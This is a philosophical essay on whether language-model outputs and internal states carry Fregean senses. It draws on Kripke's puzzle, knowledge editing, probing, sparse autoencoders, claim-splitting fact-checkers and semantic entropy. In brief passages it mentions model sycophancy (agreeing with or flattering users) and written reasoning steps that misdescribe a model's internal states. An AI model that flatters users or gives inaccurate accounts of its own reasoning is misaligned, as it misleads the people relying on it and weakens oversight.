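A Fregean can reject step 2 by saying that "Londres" and "London" have different senses, at least for Pierre. *Translating Utterances, Reporting Beliefs* discusses a similar proposal by Constantinescu, that a translation must preserve cognitive content. But if ordinary translations of names often fail to preserve the thought, Frege's claim that speakers of different languages share thoughts becomes harder to defend. Kripke also gives a version of the puzzle without translation, in which Peter hears of a pianist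 named Paderewski and a politician named Paderewski and does not realize they are the same man. Peter assents to "Paderewski had musical talent" with the pianist in mind and denies it with the politician in mind.

Kripke concluded that our practice of reporting beliefs may break down in such cases, so they can't show that names have senses. Salmon, in *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, rejects the stronger form of disquotation but keeps the ordinary one, and says that Pierre does have contradictory beliefs. He excuses Pierre because Pierre holds these beliefs under different guises. For a referentialist, believing a proposition and its negation is irrational only if one takes the proposition in the same way both times.

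Salmon supports this by carefully defining "normal speaker", "reflection" and "sincere assent". Disquotation follows logically from these definitions. His proof also assumes that "Londres est jolie" and "London is pretty" express the same proposition, which he considers trivial. Fregeans would deny this assumption, so the proof is unlikely to persuade them.

### A model that answers differently in two languages

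Earlier tests found that models' factual answers often change between languages. Suppose a multilingual model answers "Oui" when asked in French whether Charlemagne's tomb is in Aix-la-Chapelle, but "No" when asked in English whether it is in Aachen. Aix-la-Chapelle and Aachen are the French and English names for the same German city. The tomb is there, so the French answer is right.

If we apply Kripke's steps, we conclude that the model believes that the tomb is in Aachen and also believes that it is not. The table compares the conditions that Salmon lists for Pierre with what we could find out about the model.

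| Condition | Pierre | The invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks both languages normally | True in the story | It handles both languages well, but philosophers dispute whether it means anything by the words |
| Reflects on the sentence | True in the story | We can ask for step-by-step reasoning and see whether the answer changes |
| Assents sincerely | True in the story | "Oui" may come from a tendency to agree with the user |
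| Gives a stable answer | True in the story | We can repeat each question many times |
| Is not reticent | True in the story | Training may make it decline some questions |
| Is rational but does not know that the names co-refer | True in the story | We can ask whether Aix-la-Chapelle is Aachen |

The French and English sentences about the tomb are translations of each other, so they have the same truth value, whatever produced them. We can therefore say that one of the model's two answers is false without assuming that the model has beliefs.

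The doubtful step is the one from assent to belief. The disquotation principle applies only to a normal speaker who sincerely assents, so the model's failure to meet these conditions does not refute it. If the model answered "yes" and "no" about equally often to repeated questions in both languages, for example, it would have no stable answer from which to infer a belief.

If the answers were stable, the model might resemble Pierre, but only if nothing in it connected the two names. If it reliably said that Aix-la-Chapelle is Aachen, even in the same conversation, and still gave both answers about the tomb, it would have the information Pierre lacks and fail to use it. That would look more like a fault in processing than like two reasonable ways of taking one proposition.

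The stronger form of disquotation is unreliable when applied to models. Someone who sees only the English answer may conclude that the model has no information about where Charlemagne's tomb is. Salmon warns against this mistake of treating a refusal under one name as a refusal under all of them.

### The referentialist argument about outputs

A referentialist can now argue that models give us no reason to believe in senses:

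1. When two outputs differ only in co-referring names, we can explain any difference in how the model treats them by how it processes the names, or by the guises under which it takes what the outputs say.
2. Neither explanation requires the names to contribute anything except their referents to what the outputs say.
3. We should attribute senses to the content of the outputs only if explaining such differences requires them.
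4. We therefore have no reason to attribute senses to the content of the outputs.

Premise 1 fits the evidence from RedirectQA. It would also fit a perfect result on the test with C. J. Wynn and Ruth Penhale, since a referentialist can say that the model keeps track of two guises. But the part about processing proves less than it seems to, because we could presumably also explain why a person accepts one sentence and denies another by what happens in her brain, and nobody thinks that this alone shows that her words have no sense. The argument therefore depends mostly on guises, and so on whether a model has attitudes, or something close enough to them for the notion of a guise to apply.

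Premise 3 is more doubtful, because there are reasons to attribute senses to sentences other than to explain a model's behavior. A model's English sentences could still inherit senses from the way people use the names. The argument does show that differences in a model's answers do not establish that the content of its outputs includes senses. To show that the content does not include them, a referentialist also needs the arguments about human language.

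The conclusion covers only names and similar expressions. Even on Salmon's view, "the author of *Animal Farm*" contributes more than just Orwell to a sentence, because the description's parts have their own meanings.

### Whether a guise is a sense

Fregeans reply that guises are senses under another name. Salmon stipulates that if a fully rational person believes and disbelieves the same proposition, she must take it under different guises. This is very close to Frege's test for a difference of sense. If explaining what people accept, doubt and do requires something more fine-grained than referents, Fregeans see no good reason to exclude it from the content.

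Referentialists answer that guises fill only some of the roles Frege gave to senses. Guises explain rational doubt, but they need not determine a referent. Salmon allows that two exact physical duplicates could take different objects in the very same way, as the two women on Earth and Twin Earth might take different liquids. People also don't have to share a guise to agree. Suppose a biographer takes Orwell as a man whose letters she has read, while the reader with the Eton list takes him as a name on a book cover. If both accept "George Orwell wrote 1984", they believe the same thing, and the sentence has the same content and truth value for both.

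Reports that contain "I" support this answer. Williamson's example is "You believe that I was born on 6 August 1955", the date of his own birth. Frege's theory suggests that "I" should contribute the speaker's way of thinking of himself as himself. But if you thought of someone in that way, you would be thinking of yourself, so the report would attribute to you a belief about your own birthday. English speakers don't understand it that way. Fregeans have proposed that the believer's way of thinking need only be suitably related to the speaker's, but it is hard to say which relation would do.

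Synonyms are also a problem for Frege's test. "Furze" and "gorse" name the same shrub. In another of Williamson's examples, Penny learns "furze" from bushes with yellow flowers and "gorse" from brown bushes without any. She understands both words by ordinary standards but can still doubt that furze is gorse. By Frege's test the words differ in sense, although a dictionary would list them as synonyms. Likewise, in the test with the lawyer and the attorney, a synonym is a good control only if the model has learned that the two words mean the same.

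Williamson considers a Fregean who gives up senses in public language but keeps them for private thought. Such a Fregean could agree with referentialists about the sentences a model outputs and still look for something like a sense in the model's internal states.

The Fregeans are right that referents alone don't explain how a rational person uses two names for the same thing. But they need a further argument to show that whatever does explain it is part of what she says.

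### What depends on the answer

Suppose a chatbot prints "George Orwell wrote 1984", and a journalist reports, "The chatbot said that Eric Blair wrote 1984." A referentialist would count the report as true, though it may mislead readers about the words the chatbot used, while a Fregean would say it attributes the wrong thought to the sentence. The journalist can avoid the problem by quoting the exact words.

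The two sides also describe some errors differently. If the chatbot prints "George Orwell wrote 1984" and later "Eric Blair did not write 1984", a referentialist will say that it has asserted a proposition and its negation, or at least printed sentences that express them. A Fregean will say that the two thoughts contradict each other only when we add that Orwell is Blair. A developer who counts self-contradictions would therefore get a higher number on the referentialist view. But both sides agree that the second sentence is false and needs correcting, and both can check it against the same source.

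Part of the dispute is only about the word "content". Suppose two developers agree about whom each name refers to, which sentences are true, and how the model's answers will change when someone tells it that two names co-refer. One records two contents for the Orwell and Blair sentences, and the other records one content and two guises. They could translate each other's records without losing anything. They would disagree about more than the word "content" if one thought the report about Eric Blair was true and the other thought it was false, because they would then disagree about what English reports mean.

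## Reading propositions from a model's internal states

Anyone recording what a model takes to be true has to choose words for each entry. A developer could write "George Orwell wrote *1984*" or "Eric Blair wrote *1984*", and a Fregean would say that these entries record different thoughts. Chalmers proposes making such records from a model's internal states, not just its answers, and calls this program propositional interpretability.

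### From radical interpretation to a thought log

Much research on models' internal states looks for concepts. Chalmers argues that researchers need to find propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside, wanting it to be, or having a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) that it is. A system in which *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", so finding its concepts doesn't reveal which proposition it represents. Researchers also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, because it matters a great deal whether a system that represents an earthquake believes that one has happened or has one as a goal.

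Philosophers had a similar project for people in the 1970s. In 1973, Donald Davidson described "radical interpretation", in which an interpreter works out someone's beliefs, desires and meanings from behavior alone. David Lewis replied in 1974 with a version in which the interpreter knows every physical fact about the person. Nobody knows a human brain that completely, but researchers with access to a model can read all its weights and activations, so they are closer to Lewis's interpreter. This could matter for names, as with the reader who has the Eton list. Davidson's interpreter would know only that she accepts the Orwell sentence and doubts the Blair sentence. Lewis's could also look for one internal state or two behind her answers.

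Lewis wanted to know Karl's beliefs as expressed in both Karl's language and ours, so his format for an entry specifies which language the sentence belongs to. This choice is easy to forget when a model writes English, because the model's language looks the same as ours.

Chalmers wants to build a "thought log", a system that lists a model's attitudes over time, given the facts about its computation and perhaps its surroundings. The table adapts his example of a chess-playing program, with a comment on the wording of each entry.

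| Attitude | Proposition in the log | Whose way of presenting it? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | I win this game of chess | Probably the interpreter's. The program may have a state that drives it toward checkmate without any way of thinking of itself as "I". |
| Judgment, credence 0.8 | If I move Qf8, I will win | Perhaps the program's, if it reads and writes chess notation. A program that numbers the squares might present the same move differently. |
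| Goal | I move Qf8 | Unclear. "I make the winning move" might describe the goal just as well. |
| Action | I move Qf8 | The interpreter's, and harmlessly so, since any name for the move identifies what the program did. |

The log could never be complete, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the time, or the most significant ones. He also allows that some propositions may need new notation because neither language can express them.

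Researchers also need a rule for when two entries in the log are the same. If propositions consist of concepts, which Chalmers describes as a standard view, the Orwell and Blair entries may be different. Researchers could apply a rule that separates them only if their methods could detect the difference.

### Causal tracing and edited facts

Causal tracing looks for the activations that produce a particular answer. In the best-known example, from 2022, Meng and colleagues gave GPT-J "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They corrupted the activations for the tower's name so that the model no longer answered "Paris", then restored the original activations at different places to see which brought the answer back. As expected, the last layer mattered most, but certain activations in a middle layer also mattered.

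Meng and colleagues edited one layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, so the edit affected more than one sentence. But when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the tower was in Rome could use that belief whether asked about the tower or about Rome.

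These edits also depended on wording, as with "Cheese" and "Fromage", which Chalmers treats as a limitation of the method. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) give another reason for caution in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, citing a 2023 finding by Hase and colleagues that causal tracing poorly predicts where an edit will work.

We can measure how far an edit reaches by looking at ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues introduced. In the chosen layer, a matrix *W* turns a vector *k* for the subject's name, called the key, into a vector *Wk*, called the value, which later layers use. If *r* is the change in the value that would produce the new answer, ROME adds this to *W*:

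$$\Delta W = r\,\frac{k^\top C^{-1}}{k^\top C^{-1} k}$$

The matrix *C* records which keys are common in ordinary text, so that the edit disturbs them as little as possible. For the original key, the edit changes the value by exactly *r*. If another name for the same thing has the key *k′*, the edit changes its value by

$$\Delta W\,k' = \alpha\, r, \qquad \alpha = \frac{k^\top C^{-1} k'}{k^\top C^{-1} k}$$

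An *α* of 1 means that the whole edit reaches the other name, and an *α* of 0 means that none of it does.

### Edits under another name

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, a 2023 paper, introduced a test in which researchers edit a fact about something under one name and then ask about it under another. Cao and colleagues used 120 edits from its data. With ROME, which changes a model's weights, LLaMA2-7B scored 99% on the edited facts and 73% when asked under other names. The older GPT2-XL scored 96% and 53%. When the researchers instead put the new fact in LLaMA2-7B's prompt, it scored 93% under the original names and 5% under other names, so the difficulty also occurs when the weights are unchanged.

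Other edits carried over completely. *SUIT* (2025) reports that AlphaEdit and SUIT itself both scored 100% on 100 edits when tested under other names. An older method, MEMIT, scored 13%, but it had probably damaged the model more generally, since it also scored only 7% on preserving facts that should have stayed the same. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cautions that this benchmark counts only edits that pass an initial check, so the scores of two methods may cover different edits.

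If an edited model answers every question correctly when the subject is given another name, the edit does not depend on the exact string. The edit could still have acted on either a sense or a state for the referent, because a model that has learned that George Orwell is Eric Blair should change its answer under both names even if it still presents the man in two ways. A more informative test would use a model that does not identify Orwell with Blair when asked. If an edit under "George Orwell" still changed that model's answers about Blair, the names would share an internal state that the model's answer about their identity did not reflect. *UniEdit* (2025) includes questions about other names and about whether two descriptions pick out the same thing, so researchers could adapt it to look for such cases.

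### Edits in another language

In *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) edited 1,000 facts at once in Llama3-8B with MEMIT. When they made the edits in Chinese, the model scored 63% in Chinese and 20% in English. When they made them in English, it scored 75% in English and 44% in Chinese. The 44% probably doesn't reflect much transfer from English to Chinese. With a different method, the same model scored 42–43% in Chinese and about 20% in English whichever language they used for the edits, and these may be roughly the scores of a model in which no edit has worked.

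Hu and colleagues also found that the Chinese and English changes to the weights were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.03 to 0.04, where 1 means the same direction. Editing in both languages at once produced nearly the sum of the two changes. They concluded that the model stores knowledge of the two languages in separate subspaces.

This conclusion goes too far. A single edit combines a key with a change in value, so two edits with perpendicular keys are perpendicular even if they make the same change in value. A Fregean model could work this way, with different keys for the different ways of presenting Orwell and one value for the man.

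In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) separated keys from values. They edited Llama-3.1-8B in English with ROME and asked it about the same facts in four other languages. They then trained the model to give equivalent names more similar internal vectors and repeated the test. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one.

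| Language of the question | *α* before | *α* after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21 | 0.86 | 73% | 61% |
| Hindi | 0.03 | 0.62 | 50% | 50% |
| Urdu | 0.02 | 0.52 | 47% | 59% |
| Chinese | 0.09 | 0.58 | 34% | 40% |

Before this training, very little of an English edit reached the Hindi and Urdu names. Afterward, more than half of it did, but success in Hindi barely changed and success in German fell. A mismatch in values explains these results. Verma and colleagues calculated the change in value that an edit made directly in each language would need. Most of this change was perpendicular to the English one, so the English edit could not supply that part, however well the keys matched. Choosing the best layer separately for each fact reduced the mismatch only slightly.

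The success rates are hard to interpret. Even in English, the edits succeeded in only 51% of cases, and where the model has barely learned a fact, the new answer might already have been the more probable one before the edit. The different values are also weaker evidence of different senses than they seem, because a Hindi edit has to produce a Hindi answer. Part of the difference may therefore come from the wording of the answer rather than from how the model presents the subject. An experiment in English with "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" would avoid this problem, because the answer could be the same word for both names.

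Verma and colleagues say that their results do not rule out shared representations, and other work suggests that models have some. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that OLMo-7B could recall some rare facts in non-English languages because it had learned them in English, especially facts involving named things. LangEdit, an editing method from *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025), did carry edits into languages that the researchers had not used to make them. So an edit that stays in one language is poor evidence that the model has no shared state for the thing.

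### Probes for boards and small worlds

Causal tracing measures how a state affects later output, whereas probing tests what information the state carries. Belinda Li and colleagues (2021) used texts about miniature worlds, with sentences such as "The key is in the chest". Their probes could predict from the activations whether the chest contained the key. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to play the board game Othello and found that probes could determine whether, for example, a black tile was on e4.

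The Othello researchers also changed the activations to rule out a mere correlation. When they replaced the pattern for a black tile on e4 with the pattern for a white one, the network's moves suited a white tile. This is good evidence that the network used the information.

But it does not show under which description the network represents the tile. When Black is to move, "black" and "belonging to the player to move" pick out the same tiles. The researchers chose the label "black", but a network that represented tiles by whose turn it was could carry enough information to predict that label. Unlike two names for one person, which always pick out the same person, these descriptions pick out different tiles when White is to move, so one could separate them by comparing positions with different players to move.

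Feng and colleagues (2024) built a probe that assembles whole propositions. One part finds names such as "Greg" in the activations, and another finds countries such as "Italy". A "binding probe" then matches each name to its country. This matching relies on an earlier finding that when a model connects two things, their vectors share values in a particular subspace. The result is an entry such as *LivesIn(Greg, Italy)*. Chalmers considers this a step toward a thought log, because researchers no longer need a separate probe for each proposition.

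The researchers still supply the entry's words from their lists of names and countries. If the text also called Greg "the dentist", a probe for names would miss that description. Adding it to the list would produce a second entry, but wouldn't show whether the model represents both entries as being about the same man. Success with these entries also doesn't guarantee success with belief reports, since the probe for "wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" performed at chance.

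### A probe that carries over to another script

In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) asked models directly whether two names belonged to one person. They used 601 pairs, each with a person's usual name and an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname. Each name appeared both in Latin letters and in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Marathi. With questions in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognized 35.1% of the matching pairs in Latin letters and 8.5% in Devanagari. It almost always rejected names that belonged to different people.

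Gopal and colleagues then trained a probe on the model's activations for names in Latin script and tested it on the names in Devanagari. Its accuracy, averaged over matching and non-matching pairs, was 92.5%. A simple program that compared only the spelling of the names did equally well, so this result alone proved little. But when they chose non-matching names that looked more alike, the probe scored 90.8% and the spelling program 79.6%. The activations therefore contained information about identity beyond the spelling features the program compared, though familiarity with the names or subtler features of spelling could still explain some of it.

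Much of the failure came from the model's bias against answering "yes". Adding one constant to its score for "yes" raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 87.9%. This is a good reason for a thought log not to rely on answers alone. A log based on the raw answers would record that the model takes most of these pairs to be different people, even though its scores already separated matching from non-matching pairs quite well.

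Gopal and colleagues also replaced the activations for the second name in Devanagari with those from the Latin version, which made "yes" more probable. To check whether this depended on who the person was, they tried copying in activations for the wrong person. Activations for the right person had a clearly larger effect in Marathi, but not in Hindi or English. The copied activations may therefore have carried information about the person and also made "yes" more probable regardless of who it was. These tests used only 12 to 24 pairs per language, so the difference between languages may be due to chance.

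### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what its designers look for. Sparse autoencoders are networks that find features without labels. They take a vector *h* from inside a model and learn to rebuild it from a large stock of directions *d<sub>i</sub>*, using only a few at a time:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

where *b* is a constant vector and nearly all the activities *f<sub>i</sub>* are zero. Researchers then look at which texts and pictures activate each unit. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 34 million units on Claude 3 Sonnet. As Chalmers reports, just under half of the units seemed interpretable, although Claude itself did some of the interpreting.

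One unit responded to passages that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When the researchers amplified the unit, Claude's outputs became excessively focused on the bridge. Since the unit responded to both words and pictures, it did not depend on a particular string, and it seems to have tracked the bridge itself more than any one way of presenting it. But other bridges could also activate the unit, so it did not pick out a single referent very cleanly.

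A unit's label doesn't establish that the model has the concept it names. Chalmers gives the example of a unit labeled "sycophancy", which is active when the model flatters people. The model could do this without having the concept of flattery, just as a person could. A log of active units also wouldn't contain propositions, since the units for *Australia* and *hot* could both be active without the model judging that Australia is hot. Chalmers suggests combining autoencoders with binding probes, but he thinks much work remains.

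A unit for Orwell that was active for both of his names would not help an auditor much if she wanted to know how the model presented him. She would also need to find a unit that was active for only one name and affected more than the spelling of the output.

Step-by-step reasoning does not reliably solve the problem of wording, even though the model writes the propositions itself. The written steps are often inaccurate descriptions of the model's internal states, so a model that writes "Blair" in its reasoning may not have internal states that present him as Blair.

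### Objections to the program

One objection is that models have no propositional attitudes because they have no minds. Chalmers replies that researchers can use a broader notion of attitude that does not require a mind. Even a thermostat represents the current temperature in some sense and has a target temperature as its goal.

This reply is good if the aim is to predict what a system will do, but less useful for finding senses. A thermostat's state fits "It is 50 degrees Fahrenheit" and "It is 10 degrees Celsius" equally well, and the thermostat cannot accept one and doubt the other. A log could use either sentence, and neither would give the thermostat's sense, because it has none. The more systems a notion of attitude covers, the less we can infer about sense from a system's having such attitudes.

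Twin Earth raises a different problem, because researchers can't read content from internal states alone if it depends on a system's surroundings. Chalmers offers three replies: the interpreter can take facts about the surroundings into account, log only narrow content, or replace "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here". The last option is practical, but it puts a particular sense into the log. People can use a name without having such a description, as Martha did with "Obama", and a model might too. The interpreter would need evidence that the model connects "water" with being clear and nearby before using that description.

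Models also answer so inconsistently that one might deny they have beliefs. Chalmers replies that people are unreliable too. He holds that we can attribute a belief to a model where it consistently gives the same answer, whether that answer is true or false. If its answers vary with the prompt, he compares it to a person with what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between" beliefs, who may believe something only relative to a context.

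*KnowledgeSmith* (2025) found that editing a model often made it more likely to support incompatible statements about related facts. For example, an edited model might support the statement that Paris is the capital of Germany in one context and that it is the capital of France in another. A log of an edited model might therefore need to record the context of each entry.

A model's answers can vary, however, even when its attitudes are stable. Suppose a model always answers "yes" to a question about Orwell and "can't tell" to the same question about Blair. If a log identified people only by referent, these would look like unstable answers about one man. Keeping the names in the log would show two stable attitudes. Repeating each question with the same name would distinguish this pattern from instability.

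### An experiment on the person and her two names

None of these methods has shown that a model has one state for a referent and separate states for its modes of presentation. To look for such states, we could use pen names again. C. J. Wynn, who wrote *Eleven Herons*, is Ruth Penhale. Suppose that L. M. Sable, who wrote *Salt Road*, is Agnes Tor. Each novel's cover gives only the pen name. After reading all this, the model answers two questions about a name:

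- Which novel did this person write?
- Could someone who has seen only the two covers tell from this name which novel she wrote?

The answer to the first question depends on who the person is, and the answer to the second depends on how the name presents her. Researchers would search the activations at the name for one part that controls the first answer and another that controls the second. They would then copy these parts from questions about other names into the questions about C. J. Wynn. The table gives the answers we should expect if the model has both kinds of state.

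| Copied into the questions about C. J. Wynn | Which novel? | Could someone tell from the covers? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | *Eleven Herons* | yes |
| The part for the person, from "L. M. Sable" | *Salt Road* | yes |
| The part for the presentation, from "Ruth Penhale" | *Eleven Herons* | no |
| Both parts, from "Agnes Tor" | *Salt Road* | no |
| The part for the presentation, from "C J Wynn" | *Eleven Herons* | yes |

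The last row is a control for spelling. A stronger control would replace Penhale's name with "the only lawyer in Alder" and copy from "the only attorney in Alder". If that changed either answer, the part supposed to represent the presentation would depend on wording. The researchers should find the parts using some invented people and test them on others, to avoid finding a part that only recognizes the letters of "Penhale". They should also copy random parts of the same size, as Steele and colleagues did when they removed the router.

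The experiment would also be worth running before the model learns that Wynn and Penhale are the same person. The two names should then produce separate states for the person, and copying the Wynn state into a question about Penhale should change the answer from "can't tell" to *Eleven Herons*. Once the model learns the identity, the two states for the person should be interchangeable, while the states for the presentation should stay distinct.

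Researchers could extend the test to translated names. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) describes how to take the internal state for a country from a model of one language, convert it for a model of another language, and check whether the country's capital becomes a more probable answer in the second model.

If the experiment succeeded, a thought log could replace the single name with two columns, one for the person and one for the way the model presents her.

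## Checking a model's claims: the fact stated and the way it is stated

Most auditors cannot inspect a model's activations, so they work from its text. Suppose a chatbot writes, "The capital of the Ottoman Empire in 1900 was Constantinople." An auditor could record the exact words, what each expression refers to, what would have to be the case for the sentence to be true, and whether it is the case. Depending on the purpose of the audit, she could also record that the sentence presents the city as Constantinople and not as Istanbul.

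### When the referents are enough

In an ordinary sentence, replacing one name with another for the same thing doesn't change whether the claim is true. The auditor can therefore replace "Constantinople" with an identifier, such as the city's Wikidata ID, and check the claim against any source about that city.

The swap is safe only if the rest of the sentence keeps its meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "The man behind Fred saw him leave." Suppose the man behind Fred is also the man in front of Bill. Swapping the descriptions gives "The man in front of Bill saw him leave", where "him" refers to Bill instead of Fred. A program that swaps expressions before checking a text should therefore first work out what each pronoun refers to.

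The swap also relies on the two names having the same referent. A source about Istanbul supports a claim about Constantinople only because they are the same city. Nobody needs to write that down, but if the claim is about a company that has changed its name, or about one of several people called John Smith, the identity may be the weakest part of the check. The auditor should then record her evidence for it. (If the name refers to nothing, as with a fabricated citation, she has no referent to look up.)

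### When they are not

Reports of what people said or believed need more care. Suppose an editor said in 1935 that Eric Blair would never write a good novel, and a model writes, "In 1935, an editor said that the author of *1984* would never write a good novel." The report is true on the *de re* reading, because Blair is the author of *1984*. But the book came out in 1949, so the editor could not have thought of him that way. An auditor who checked only the referents would miss this mismatch.

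The auditor shouldn't insist on the speaker's own words either. Williamson points out that the words in a belief report mean what the person making the report means by them. If someone asks how many people know that gorse has yellow flowers, "gorse" cannot take a different meaning for each of those people. If a letter writer says he disliked Constantinople, a model can therefore report that he disliked Istanbul. She should check whether the new description adds something the writer did not know or would not have accepted.

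A true claim can also mislead through the names or descriptions it uses. "The company's largest shareholder called the new product a triumph" sounds like outside praise, but the largest shareholder may be the chief executive. "C. J. Wynn and Ruth Penhale both recommend *Eleven Herons*" is true if one woman recommends her own novel under both names, but most readers would think two people recommend it. A referentialist can agree that these sentences mislead, so on either view the auditor has to record the names and descriptions used.

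Finally, a model can make a true claim about Constantinople while treating it and Istanbul as different cities. The error would show if the model added that the government later moved from Constantinople to Istanbul. Otherwise, the auditor would need to ask about the city under both names to detect it, as in the RedirectQA tests.

### Splitting a text into claims

Automated checkers usually split a text into short claims, search for evidence about each, and have a language model judge whether the evidence supports it. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has a model split the text in four steps. The model selects a sentence with something to verify, rewrites it to stand alone, identifies the relationships in it, and lists the separate claims. *DecMetrics* (2025) rewrites the claims after the split and also filters out unverifiable ones, such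 as hypotheticals.

Rewriting a sentence so that it stands alone can change its sense. A program that replaces "he" in "He wrote *1984*" has to choose a name, and the sentence is true with either "George Orwell" or "Eric Blair". The choice matters in "She did not know that he had written *1984*". If "she" is the reader with the Eton list, the sentence may be true with "Eric Blair" but is false, on the usual reading, with "George Orwell".

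Splitting can also lose context. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, use the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." A checker that treats this as one claim will reject all of it if only the year is wrong. One that splits it too finely may check the population without the year. TriQua stores a core claim, that France has a population of 64.5 million, and attaches the year and the exclusion as qualifiers. It then scores a text by

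$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of supported units}}{\text{total number of units}}$$

where the core claim and each qualifier count as one unit. If only the year were wrong, this sentence would score 2/3 instead of 0.

On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, the scores correlated at 0.89 to 0.91 with scores based on human judgments, depending on which model did the checking. An older method that splits text into simple triples did about as well with most of the models, but its scores were further from the human ones on average.

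Splitting a claim into parts does not always improve the verdict. When Liu and colleagues gave models short claims together with the evidence, checking each claim whole worked better. Qwen3.5-122B scored 87.6% this way on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, compared with 83.5% when it split the claims using TriQua. One cause was that rejecting any part meant rejecting the whole claim. *CLATTER* (2025) uses the same rule in its prompts, so a checker that wrongly rejects one part of a true claim will reject the whole claim.

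Reported speech is a risk here too. TriQua allows qualifiers that give the source of a claim. Suppose a text says, "According to the mayor, the bridge is safe," and the program stores "the bridge is safe" as the core claim. If the bridge is unsafe, the text could lose a point for a claim that only the mayor made.

### Grouping answers by mutual entailment

Checking a claim against evidence shows whether it is true. A different check tests whether the model would give the same answer again. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) wanted to detect "confabulations", answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random choice of tokens. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets might sometimes name the right form of a protein and sometimes a different one.

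Their method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question.
3. Calculate how evenly the answers are spread over the groups.

The question matters in the second step because "Paris" alone is not a statement, so it entails nothing. As an answer to "What is the capital of France?", it entails that the capital of France is Paris.

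If *K* answers fall into *M* groups and *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of answers in group *k*, the simplest version of semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k \ln p_k$$

The result is in nats, the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms. It is 0 when all the answers are in one group, and ln *K* when each of the *K* answers has its own group. *HalluScan* (2026) divides by ln *K* to get a score between 0 and 1.

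Farquhar and colleagues tested how well semantic entropy predicts errors using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. Over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, and entropy calculated from the exact wording averaged 0.691.

For longer texts, they split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Regenerating a sentence would not have worked, because the new one might be about the person's family instead of her job.

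The method cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. If all ten answers about the Ottoman capital were "Ankara", the entropy would be 0 even though every answer would be false.

### Ten answers about the Ottoman capital

Suppose we ask a model ten times which city was the Ottoman capital in 1900. It answers "Istanbul" five times, "Constantinople" three times and "Ankara" twice. If we group the answers by name, the entropy is

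$$-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 1.03$$

If we group them by referent, "Istanbul" and "Constantinople" belong together:

$$-(0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 0.50$$

The model and its answers are the same, but the measured uncertainty is about twice as high when the answers are grouped by name. A developer who flagged every question with an entropy above 0.8 would flag this one only if she grouped the answers that way.

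Grouping these answers by Fregean sense would also give 1.03, because the names have different senses. Grouping by wording and grouping by sense would give different results if two of the five "Istanbul" answers were "It was Istanbul." Grouping by the exact string would then give four groups and an entropy of 1.37, while the other two figures would stay the same.

The instruction to group by mutual entailment doesn't determine which figure is right. If Kripke is right about names, the two sentences about the capital are true in exactly the same possible situations, so in that sense each entails the other. But nobody could infer one from the other without knowing that Istanbul is Constantinople. Farquhar and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to judge whether one answer "semantically entail[s]" the other, without specifying whether it could use such knowledge. They note that theories of meaning are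 contested, but think many of the difficulties can be set aside for a particular use.

This is reasonable if the user decides what she wants to know. If she asked which city was the capital, 0.50 is the better figure, because eight of the ten answers refer to the same city. If she asked what name English maps used for it in 1900, "Istanbul" and "Constantinople" are different answers.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measures uncertainty about a single claim instead. It groups the sampled answers by whether they entail the claim, contradict it or do neither. For the claim that the capital was Istanbul, a judge that treated "Constantinople" and "Istanbul" as names for the same city would count eight answers for and two against, giving 0.50 again. A judge that treated "Constantinople" as contradicting the claim would count five on each side, giving 0.69.

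Even if we ask the model for a probability, we still have to choose how finely to distinguish propositions. Suppose it gives 0.9 when we ask whether the capital was Istanbul and 0.6 when we ask whether it was Constantinople. For a referentialist, these are the same proposition. Williamson notes that the referentialist's rule for belief, that believing a proposition under one guise is enough to believe it, would give this proposition two different probabilities. An auditor would have to record both names or adopt a rule for combining the probabilities.

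### How current methods choose a grain

Some recent methods are designed to group answers by referent. The prompt in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) instructs a model to group two answers if and only if they refer to the same entity, fact, number or date. Its examples include "Amy Adams" and "Amy Lou Adams". A model that followed this prompt correctly would give 0.50 for the Ottoman capital.

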